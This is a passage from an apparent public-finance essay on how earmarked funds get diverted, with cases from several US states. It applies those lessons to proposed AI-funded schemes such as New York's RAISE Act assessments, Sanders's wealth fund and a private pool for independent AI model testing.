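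*Earmarked Taxation* (Bös 1999) explains that Buchanan reversed the usual view of earmarks. Earlier economists had imagined one well-informed planner setting both taxes and spending, for whom an earmark is just another constraint. Buchanan divided the decisions between a budget office and a voter, and in that setting an earmark gives the voter more freedom. Bös objected that even then the voter doesn't decide alone, because some agency has to write the ballot question and will have its own interest in the answer.

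The bargain also works only under three conditions, which Ergas lists in *New policies create a new politics*, an Australian paper on climate policy: the tax must be a sensible price for the benefit, it must determine how much the government spends on that benefit, and taxpayers must be able to check. Lotteries fail the first condition because the cost of a losing ticket doesn't reflect what an art gallery is worth. Substitution violates the second because the earmarked money replaces other funding instead of adding to it.

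People who had paid for a benefit had reason to feel cheated when the state took the money, but they had a case in court only where a trust or contract had put the promise into legal form. Doctors in Wisconsin and New Hampshire, who had paid for insurance cover, won their cases and fit Buchanan's account well. Arizona's lettuce growers and Colorado's fuel distributors had made much the same kind of bargain, but they lost.

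Many of the other earmarks did not ask taxpayers to pay for a benefit they would receive themselves. Cigarette and opioid companies paid the settlements, the prevention fund has no tax of its own, and Arizona's smokers paid for programs that served young children.

*The broken bridge of public finance*, a 2020 article in *Public Choice*, argues that legislatures have mostly defeated Buchanan's hopes. Its main case is taxes on sugary drinks, and it calls earmarking a "smokescreen" that often hides spending on other things. That criticism is fair for substitution, but too sweeping for funds like Florida's, where the legislature has to spend the promised amount.

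### Earmarking against the next government

Brett and Keen (2000) give the other account in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*. They argue that governments often tie green taxes to particular programs, instead of using the money to cut other taxes, because a politician who cares about the environment may soon be voted out and replaced by one who doesn't. An earmark wastes some money by making the budget rigid, but it may stop the successor from wasting more.

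In a simplified form, the politician should earmark when

p × W > C

A politician should earmark when pW > C, where p is the chance of losing power, W is the loss if a successor misuses the revenue, and C is the cost of the earmark's rigidity. Suppose W is $50 million and C is $20 million. A politician with a 60 percent chance of losing should earmark, because the expected loss is $30 million, but one with a 20 percent chance should not, because the expected loss is only $10 million. This matches Brett and Keen's result that politically weak green politicians are the most likely to earmark. They also found that the earmark lets such a politician set a higher pollution tax than would otherwise make sense, though the tax is still lower than the damage the pollution does.

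Several of the federal cases fit this account closely. Commerce officials signed the Natcast agreement four days before the presidency changed hands. Congress began funding public broadcasting in advance after Nixon vetoed money for it. Florida's health groups had a similar motive in 2006, although they were outside government and distrusted the sitting legislature.

The theory explains who wants an earmark better than it explains which earmarks last. Glazer and Proost (2007), in *Earmarking*, pointed out that existing research had not explained why a later government would obey an earlier one's earmark. The cases suggest that it often doesn't, unless somebody else can make it. The weak incumbents Brett and Keen describe have the most to gain from a lasting earmark, but they rarely have the time or the allies to amend a constitution. Oklahoma's trust, by contrast, had the support of the governor,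 the attorney general and the legislature's leaders from the start.

Glazer and Proost, and also Ergas, instead read Brett and Keen's model as treating the earmark as a signal. On this reading, a politician who planned to waste the money would never promise to dedicate it, so the promise shows voters whom they can trust. If so, an earmark could help its author even if it later fails, because it has already won over the voters. That might help explain why legislatures keep passing earmarks they can repeal at any time.

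### The case for letting legislatures decide

Strong protection reduces democratic control over spending, because legislators elected to weigh schools against hospitals cannot reallocate protected money. Glazer and Proost give the example of a government that has money to spare for rural roads but cannot afford to improve its railways. They also cite an older list of objections, including that earmarks infringe on the powers of legislatures. In a recession, cuts fall harder on unprotected programs.

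A protected program can also outlive its usefulness. Ergas argues that earmarked revenue gives a program a monopoly, which weakens the pressure to perform well. Interest groups can then concentrate on defending one tax. By his account, studies of European road charges earmarked for public transport generally found the earmarking wasteful, and many of the projects had very low returns.

Sometimes an earmarked tax raises more than its purpose requires. Bös describes a German state tax on water users that was meant to compensate farmers for environmental restrictions. The government dropped the earmark when it became clear that the tax raised more than the compensation required. That is hard to call a raid, though water users might have preferred a lower tax.

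The emergency argument applies to fewer of these cases than legislators have claimed. Minnesota in 2003 and Arizona in 2009 had serious deficits, but New Hampshire's court found no emergency behind the $110 million transfer, and Congress cut the prevention fund partly to pay for a payroll tax cut. A legislature that thinks a program has failed can end the charge that pays for it. If it keeps the charge and spends the money elsewhere, it needs to justify that decision separately.

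A good protection could answer much of the objection by including a way to end or change it. A time limit, like ClearWay's 25-year life, protected the money without binding Minnesotans forever. A scheduled review is gentler, but whoever runs it may benefit from the result. Britain's 2026 lottery consultation, for example, is run by a government that would save money if the lottery paid for more public services. An outside reviewer who could recommend closing a program or lowering its fee, but not moving the money, would have less to gain.

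Another option is to let a supermajority release the money. Past votes show how much the threshold matters:

| Vote | In favor | Would two-thirds have stopped it? | Would three-fourths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, public broadcasting, 2025 | 51 to 48 (52%) | Yes | Yes |
| Florida Senate, health endowment, 2021 | 28 to 12 (70%) | No | Yes |
| Florida House, health endowment, 2021 | 80 to 36 (69%) | No | Yes |
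| Oklahoma Senate, control of trust's board, 2025 | 36 to 8 (82%) | No | No |

Where one party dominates, even a three-fourths vote requirement may be too low to protect anything. Arizona also requires the new use to serve the original purpose, which rules out using the money for emergencies altogether. A better compromise might be to allow a loan in a declared emergency if a supermajority approves it and it carries interest and a fixed repayment date. The date is essential, as Britain's lottery distributors have found with the Olympic land.

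### Limits of the comparison

Most of the marks in the table rest on one or two cases, and some are debatable. ClearWay counts as having held, but nobody is known to have tried to take its money. The opioid settlements count as having held against sweeps, but the largest are only a few years old and have not been through a deep recession. All but one of the cases are American.

The table also overrepresents funds that were raided or challenged, because a fund that pays for its purpose for 40 years doesn't produce a lawsuit or a headline. Ordinary statutes may therefore protect money more often than the table suggests. Court rulings have a similar bias. People seldom sue when they are sure to lose, and a legislature has little reason to try a sweep that its lawyers think is plainly illegal, so the strongest protections may leave no record.

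The effect of public support is even harder to separate from that of legal form, because the funds with constitutional protection were already popular and legislators might have left them alone anyway. Contrasts between funds within Florida and within Minnesota suggest that legal form mattered in its own right, but those funds also differed in size and design.

A better test would record the legal protection, balance and political support of every special fund in a state before a recession, not just the famous ones, and then track which funds the legislature took money from. Arizona's 2008 bill would be a good place to start, because it took money from 104 funds at once and these could be compared with the funds it left alone.

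## How proposed AI funds would stand up to diversion

Legislators and researchers have proposed several funds that AI companies would pay for. New York has already passed a law that will charge large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them, starting in 2027. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to put half of each large AI company's shares in a public wealth fund, and other members would tax AI companies to pay for worker training or job creation. Two researchers have suggested a private pool to pay for independent tests of AI models.

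| Plan | Who pays | Who holds the money | Permitted uses | Who can change it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | State financial regulator | Administering the act | State legislature | No refund of unspent money |
| Sanders's wealth fund | AI companies, in shares | Treasury trust fund | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing, environment | Congress | Congress must vote on every payout |
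| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Leading AI companies, by a method still open | Federal trust fund | Worker training, energy, water | Congress | May start with money from other programs |
| House tax on tokens or revenue | Large AI companies | Federal trust fund | Public-interest jobs, training | Congress | Treasury may suspend the tax in an emergency |
| AI Assessment Fund | AI companies, voluntarily | Independent nonprofit | Outside tests of AI models | The companies and the nonprofit | Companies may stop paying |

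Only the New York charge and the private pool are mainly about AI safety.

### New York's assessments on AI developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's AI safety law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee these developers.

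The law defines a large developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must pay pro rata shares of the "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" of administering the law. The law bars a company that doesn't pay from operating its most powerful models in the state.

The law is much stricter about collecting the money than about spending it. It sets no cap on the total, doesn't explain how to calculate each company's share, names no separate account and requires no refund of unspent money. From 2028 the office must report every year on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to report what the assessments paid for.

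New York's new AI oversight office has little money to divert for now. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But New York has charged insurers for their own regulation under very similar wording, and those assessments grew to cover much more than that.

### The insurers' lawsuit

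New York's insurers each pay a pro rata share of what the department spends to regulate them. They receive quarterly bills, and any insurer that has overpaid can take a refund or a credit at the end of the year.

In 2008 the assessments came to more than $340 million, of which $111 million paid for programs outside the insurance department, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NYIA Opposes Tax Proposal* (2008). The governor's deficit plan that winter would have added another $140 million for such programs, raising their share to just over half of the enlarged total.

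The insurers' trade association sued in January 2010, alleging that the state had been misusing the assessments for more than a decade, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Group Sues State of New York* (2010). By 2015, the association said 70 percent of the assessments went to other agencies' programs, Insurance Journal's *NYIA* (2015) reported.

The state had written other agencies' programs into the department's budget, so insurers had to cover them as departmental expenses. In 2009 and 2010 the legislature also passed six laws that set the insurers' total bill at the amount appropriated for the department, even if it spent less. If the department spent $480 million of a $500 million budget, for example, insurers would normally have got $20 million back, but these laws let the state move that money to the general fund. The state transferred more than $89 million this way.

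Five appeals judges ruled unanimously against the insurers on both practices in *New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York* (Clark, 2016). The state's highest court refused to hear a further appeal (*New York Ins. Ass'n v. State*, New York Court of Appeals, 2017).

The insurers argued that the charge had become a tax where it funded the other agencies' programs. New York's constitution requires a law to state a tax distinctly. Colorado's court had decided a similar question mainly by asking why the legislature imposed the charge. Clark also looked at what the money bought. A charge counts as a tax if the spending isn't reasonably necessary to the agency's regulatory work, or if the companies that pay get neither most of the benefit nor a proportionate share of it.

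The state passed this seemingly demanding test with sworn statements from program employees, who explained how each program served the department's purposes. The insurers did not produce enough evidence to dispute the statements.

On the $89 million, Clark agreed that the refund rule had given insurers a property right. But an insurer could not know whether it had overpaid until the fiscal year ended, and the legislature had passed each of the six laws before then. The legislature had therefore canceled the right before it vested (before the insurers fully owned it). The reasoning is logical, but it leaves the refund rule with little force, because a legislature that plans ahead can cancel the refund every year.

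Insurers also had only four months to challenge how officials had calculated each quarterly bill, and by the time they sued, the deadline had passed for every bill except the one from November 2009.

### What AI developers could expect

AI developers would have a weaker claim to a refund than the insurers had, because the RAISE Act does not promise one. They would have a slightly better argument that the money was spent on an improper purpose, because their assessments may pay only for administering the Act. On any ordinary reading, that excludes a state program to retrain office workers. But the legislature could still fund such a program from the assessments by passing a budget bill that applies "notwithstanding" the RAISE Act.

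Some cases would be much closer. In November 2026 the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The unit belongs to another agency, but enforcing the act is arguably part of administering it. If the state billed developers for the unit, a court that followed Clark would probably allow the charge.

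Billing developers for other programs would not necessarily take money from the oversight office. Suppose the office costs $12 million, six developers share the bill equally, and the legislature adds $18 million of unrelated programs. Each company's bill rises from $2 million to $5 million, and the office still gets its $12 million. The harm would come later, when the office needed a larger budget and the companies could point out that most of their money already went to other programs.

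### Sanders's wealth fund

On June 18, 2026, Sanders released the text of a much larger plan, a U.S. Senate bill called the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, including AI chip makers and data center operators. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. It would also have to match any shares it issued later.

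A seven-member commission would manage the shares in a Treasury trust fund. Each year, amounts equal to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, "are authorized to be appropriated." Congress would still have to vote to release the money, so the bill guarantees no payout. If the fund were worth $1 trillion, Congress could appropriate up to about $50 billion in a year.

The fund might also run short of cash for payouts. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares, and many fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none. If dividends came to 1 percent of the shares' value, a $1 trillion fund would receive $10 billion, and the commission would have to decide whether to sell shares to cover the rest of the payout.

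Congress could spend the payouts on direct payments to the public and on "a decent and dignified standard of living," which the bill says includes health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. The federal government already spends heavily on all four, so Congress could appropriate $50 billion from the fund for health care, cut ordinary health spending by $50 billion, and still comply with the bill.

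Direct payments would be harder to replace in this way because people notice when a check shrinks, though noticing may not prevent cuts. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, and the payments it lists for Alaska fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

The bill has one accidental advantage over a permanent appropriation. Congress offset other spending by cutting the prevention fund's future money, but it could not do the same with payouts it had not yet approved.

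The bill sets aside none of the payouts for AI safety and instead pursues safety through the government's votes as a shareholder. The commission must manage the fund to promote public safety, among other goals, and its representatives on company boards must advance those goals even when that reduces profits. If this worked, it could affect safety more than any research grant.

It would depend on who the commissioners were, however, and the bill's limit on firing them is probably void. The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The law on the Federal Trade Commission used the same three grounds, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in that law by 6 votes to 3 on June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders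 released his text.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent, which courts had at first applied broadly to commissions of this kind. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), reads the decision as covering independent executive agencies in general. In a separate and narrower ruling, the Court faulted the administration for firing a Federal Reserve official without letting her argue her case, so the central bank may keep some protection.

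A president could probably dismiss all seven commissioners, because the bill puts the commission inside the Treasury and tells it to use its shareholder votes for public purposes, which looks much like executive power. Sanders's supporters could argue that managing shares is more like running a pension fund than regulating an industry. Even if a president did dismiss the commissioners, replacements would have to come from lists that congressional leaders submit, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

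The ruling matters less for Sanders's payouts, which Congress controls, than for a federal fund whose board chooses grants. Oklahoma's tobacco trust survived an attack on its board because the state constitution gave directors seven-year terms. Congress can set similar terms by law, but it probably can't stop a president from removing directors early if the board exercises executive power.

### Taxes for workers and jobs

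*AI for America*, a roadmap from the office of Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, proposes an AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund with mandatory spending for job training and for energy and water infrastructure. The roadmap leaves the source of revenue open. AI companies might, for example, pay for their heavy use of power, water and land, or give up part of their profits from AI-powered advertising.

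The proposed fund resembles the prevention fund with a revenue source added. Congress could still cut the fund's future spending as an offset in the same way, by continuing to collect the new revenue while lowering the amount the fund may spend. Kelly wants the fund "insulated from short-term political or business pressures" but doesn't explain how.

The roadmap also suggests starting the fund partly with money from federal programs that are "no longer relevant or useful." Some of those programs may deserve to end. But if Congress closed a $200 million training program and put the money toward a $1 billion training fund, total funding for training would rise by only $800 million.

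Kelly's chapter on the fund reserves no share for AI safety. It mentions "responsible deployment" as something the money would support but does not define the term. The roadmap covers public trust in AI in a separate chapter.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is more specific. Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on August 6, 2026. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an AI company would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of its tokens (the small units of data that its models process) and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. A company with $10 billion worth of tokens and $8 billion in revenue from those sources would owe $240 million, since the token calculation gives $200 million and the revenue calculation gives $240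 million.

All the receipts would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. The agency would make grants to create jobs in 17 areas, including child care, health and housing. Neither the summary nor the sponsors' statement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), mentions money for AI safety.

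Both tax rates would rise with unemployment, so the tax would tend to raise more when more people needed jobs. This is sensible, but the fund would also be largest when ordinary tax revenue was weakest, which is when legislatures have usually looked for balances to take. The federal government can borrow more easily than a state during a recession, so the temptation to divert the money should be smaller than it was in Arizona or Minnesota.

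Substitution is a more likely problem, because many of the grants would go to states, cities and schools for work they already pay for. A city could let 50 child care jobs lapse and create 50 new ones with a federal grant. According to PolicyRisk, up to 20 percent of the money could also go to training under an existing federal workforce law, which would let Congress cut the regular budget for that training.

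The bill would also let the Treasury cut the fund's revenue without a new law, because it could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. An administration that disliked the tax might interpret "emergency" broadly.

Other senators have similar priorities. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, would create a temporary fund for workers and pay for it through AI infrastructure to avoid taxing the use of AI. Osmonbekov describes tax proposals from Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren that would also help workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, to be "redistributed in some way" by the government, but his suggestion does not yet earmark the money.

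Legislators have an obvious reason to put workers first. Laid-off workers know who they are and can vote, while people who never suffer an AI disaster won't know that a safety program protected them. If Congress later broadened one of these funds to include AI safety, safety programs would have to compete with job training and housing for money every year.

### A private pool for testing AI models

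In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund for safety alone. They worry that many organizations that test AI models are small and may come to depend on the companies whose models they test. They compare this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from the company.

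Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the testers. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. A company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already has an AI Safety Fund, could provide the initial money.

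A legislature would find this money hard to sweep, because it would belong to a nonprofit and never enter a treasury. The main risk comes from the companies. A voluntary contributor that disliked a tester's findings could stop paying, or pay less by classifying a new data center as ordinary cloud computing. Koivula and Tlaie want companies that retaliate against testers to face sanctions, but a voluntary fund can do little to a member willing to leave. A ten-year contract that the nonprofit could enforce in court would be stronger protection.

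Substitution could happen inside the companies as well. A developer that paid $50 million into the pool might cancel $50 million of its own contracts with testers. This is partly the aim, because the pool is meant to replace payments that compromise the testers. The switch would make the tests more independent, but it wouldn't pay for more of them.

### What could happen to $500 million a year

Suppose Congress promised an AI safety fund $500 million a year, and the government already spent $400 million a year on the same work from general revenue. Both figures are invented for illustration.

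The prevention fund's agencies received 53 percent of the amount in the original law. At the same rate, the safety fund would receive about $267 million. Congress might then reduce the ordinary budget because the fund was covering some of the work. The net gain is

G = P × a × (1 − s)

where P is the amount promised, a is the share that arrives, and s is the share of the arriving money that replaces ordinary spending. Here are four possible outcomes, in millions of dollars a year:

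| | From the fund | Ordinary budget | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress keeps the promise | 500 | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Cut like the prevention fund | 267 | 400 | 667 | 267 |
| Same cut, and 40 percent of the rest replaces ordinary money | 267 | 293 | 560 | 160 |
| Same cut, and all of the rest replaces ordinary money | 267 | 133 | 400 | 0 |

The 40 percent figure is the middle of the range that Evans and Zhang's study of American school lotteries implies. In the last row, the fund still pays out $267 million a year, but total spending on safety is unchanged.

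The real result could be better. Most of the prevention fund's losses came from Congress postponing increases it had promised for later years, and a fund with a flat amount has no increases to postpone. Substitution is also limited by the size of the ordinary budget. If that budget were only $50 million, Congress could cut no more than $50 million from it. But Congress could still withhold increases it would otherwise have approved as AI became more powerful, and that loss would be almost impossible to measure.

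After 14 years of 3 percent inflation, even the full $500 million would buy only what about $330 million bought at the start.

### Clauses for a fund that lasts

The record favors a fund that combines several protections, since each blocks only some routes. These draft clauses are for a nonprofit research institute that AI developers would pay for:

| Draft clause | Route it blocks | Main cost | Could Congress make it last? |
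|---|---|---|---|
| The institute owns each payment from the moment it arrives and holds it in irrevocable trust for the work below. | Sweep, withholding | The government can't easily recover money from a bad institute | Mostly, for money already paid |
| Each developer signs a ten-year contract to pay the institute. | Cut at source | Developers will want something in return | Partly |
| The money may pay only for research, testing and standards that reduce the risk of serious harm from AI. It may not pay for job training or another agency's programs. | Wider purpose | Excludes useful work that nobody foresaw | No |
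| The government shall spend at least $400 million a year on this work from other revenue, adjusted for inflation. | Substitution | Budget cuts fall harder on other programs | No |
| Nobody may sell or borrow against future payments. | Sale of future income | The institute can't raise a large sum at the start | No |
| The legislature may borrow the balance only in an emergency and by a two-thirds vote. It must pay interest and repay the loan within three years. | Sweep | Slower help in a real emergency | No |

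A later Congress could repeal any clause marked "no" in the last column by ordinary law, and only a constitutional amendment could prevent that. States can put such clauses in their constitutions, as Florida did with its tobacco minimum. Congress also can't hold a binding national vote before changing a fund, whereas a binding state vote kept the money in Oklahoma's trust in 2020.

The ownership clause is the most useful protection within Congress's power. To avoid Natcast's fate, Congress would have to authorize the institute expressly. The institute should only pay for research and tests, because if it also regulated companies, opponents could claim that Congress had unlawfully delegated government power to a private body. It should receive one year's money at a time to avoid the complaints about oversight that the green bank grants attracted.

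A legal trust also needs somebody who can enforce it. Retirement savers can do this because the money is theirs. A U.S. House of Representatives bill on worker retirement accounts has sections on the managers' fiduciary duties, penalties and bonding. AI safety is supposed to benefit everyone, so no one person has an obvious claim. The law could give the right to sue to researchers with signed grants and to developers that have paid. Researchers have the better incentives. Developers might enforce the spending rules well, but if the money came back to them whenever the institute broke a rule, they would also gain from its failure.

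AI developers would need a reason to sign a contract containing the clause. Drug companies accepted the opioid settlements to end thousands of lawsuits, and a state might get AI developers to agree to payments in a similar settlement. Without a lawsuit to settle or some other benefit to offer, a legislature would probably have to use a tax or fee, which a later legislature could lower.

The spending minimum should be a stated amount, not a share of past budgets, because the government may have spent little on AI safety before. The purpose clause also has to be specific, because officials could describe much of computer science as making AI safer. A ban on selling future payments matters most where the payments are reliable. At 6 percent interest, selling ten years of $500 million annual payments would raise about $3.7 billion at once, which would tempt a government with a deficit.

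Congress can't make these clauses permanent, but it has weaker substitutes. It could exempt the fund from the fast procedure in the Impoundment Control Act, so that canceling the money would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. It could also give the money no expiry date and require payment early in the fiscal year. A determined majority could still undo these protections, but it would have to do more than pass one rescission bill.

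New York could improve its own law more simply. The legislature could require the department to publish what the assessments pay for, forbid it to bill developers for other agencies' programs, and add a refund clause that answers Clark's reasoning:

> Each developer owns its share of any unspent money from the day it pays. The department shall return that share within 90 days after the fiscal year ends.

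A court might still decide that nobody can own an overpayment before its size is known, and a later budget law could cancel the refund for future payments. But the clause would give developers a much better claim to money they had already paid, and it would cost the state very little while the office is small.
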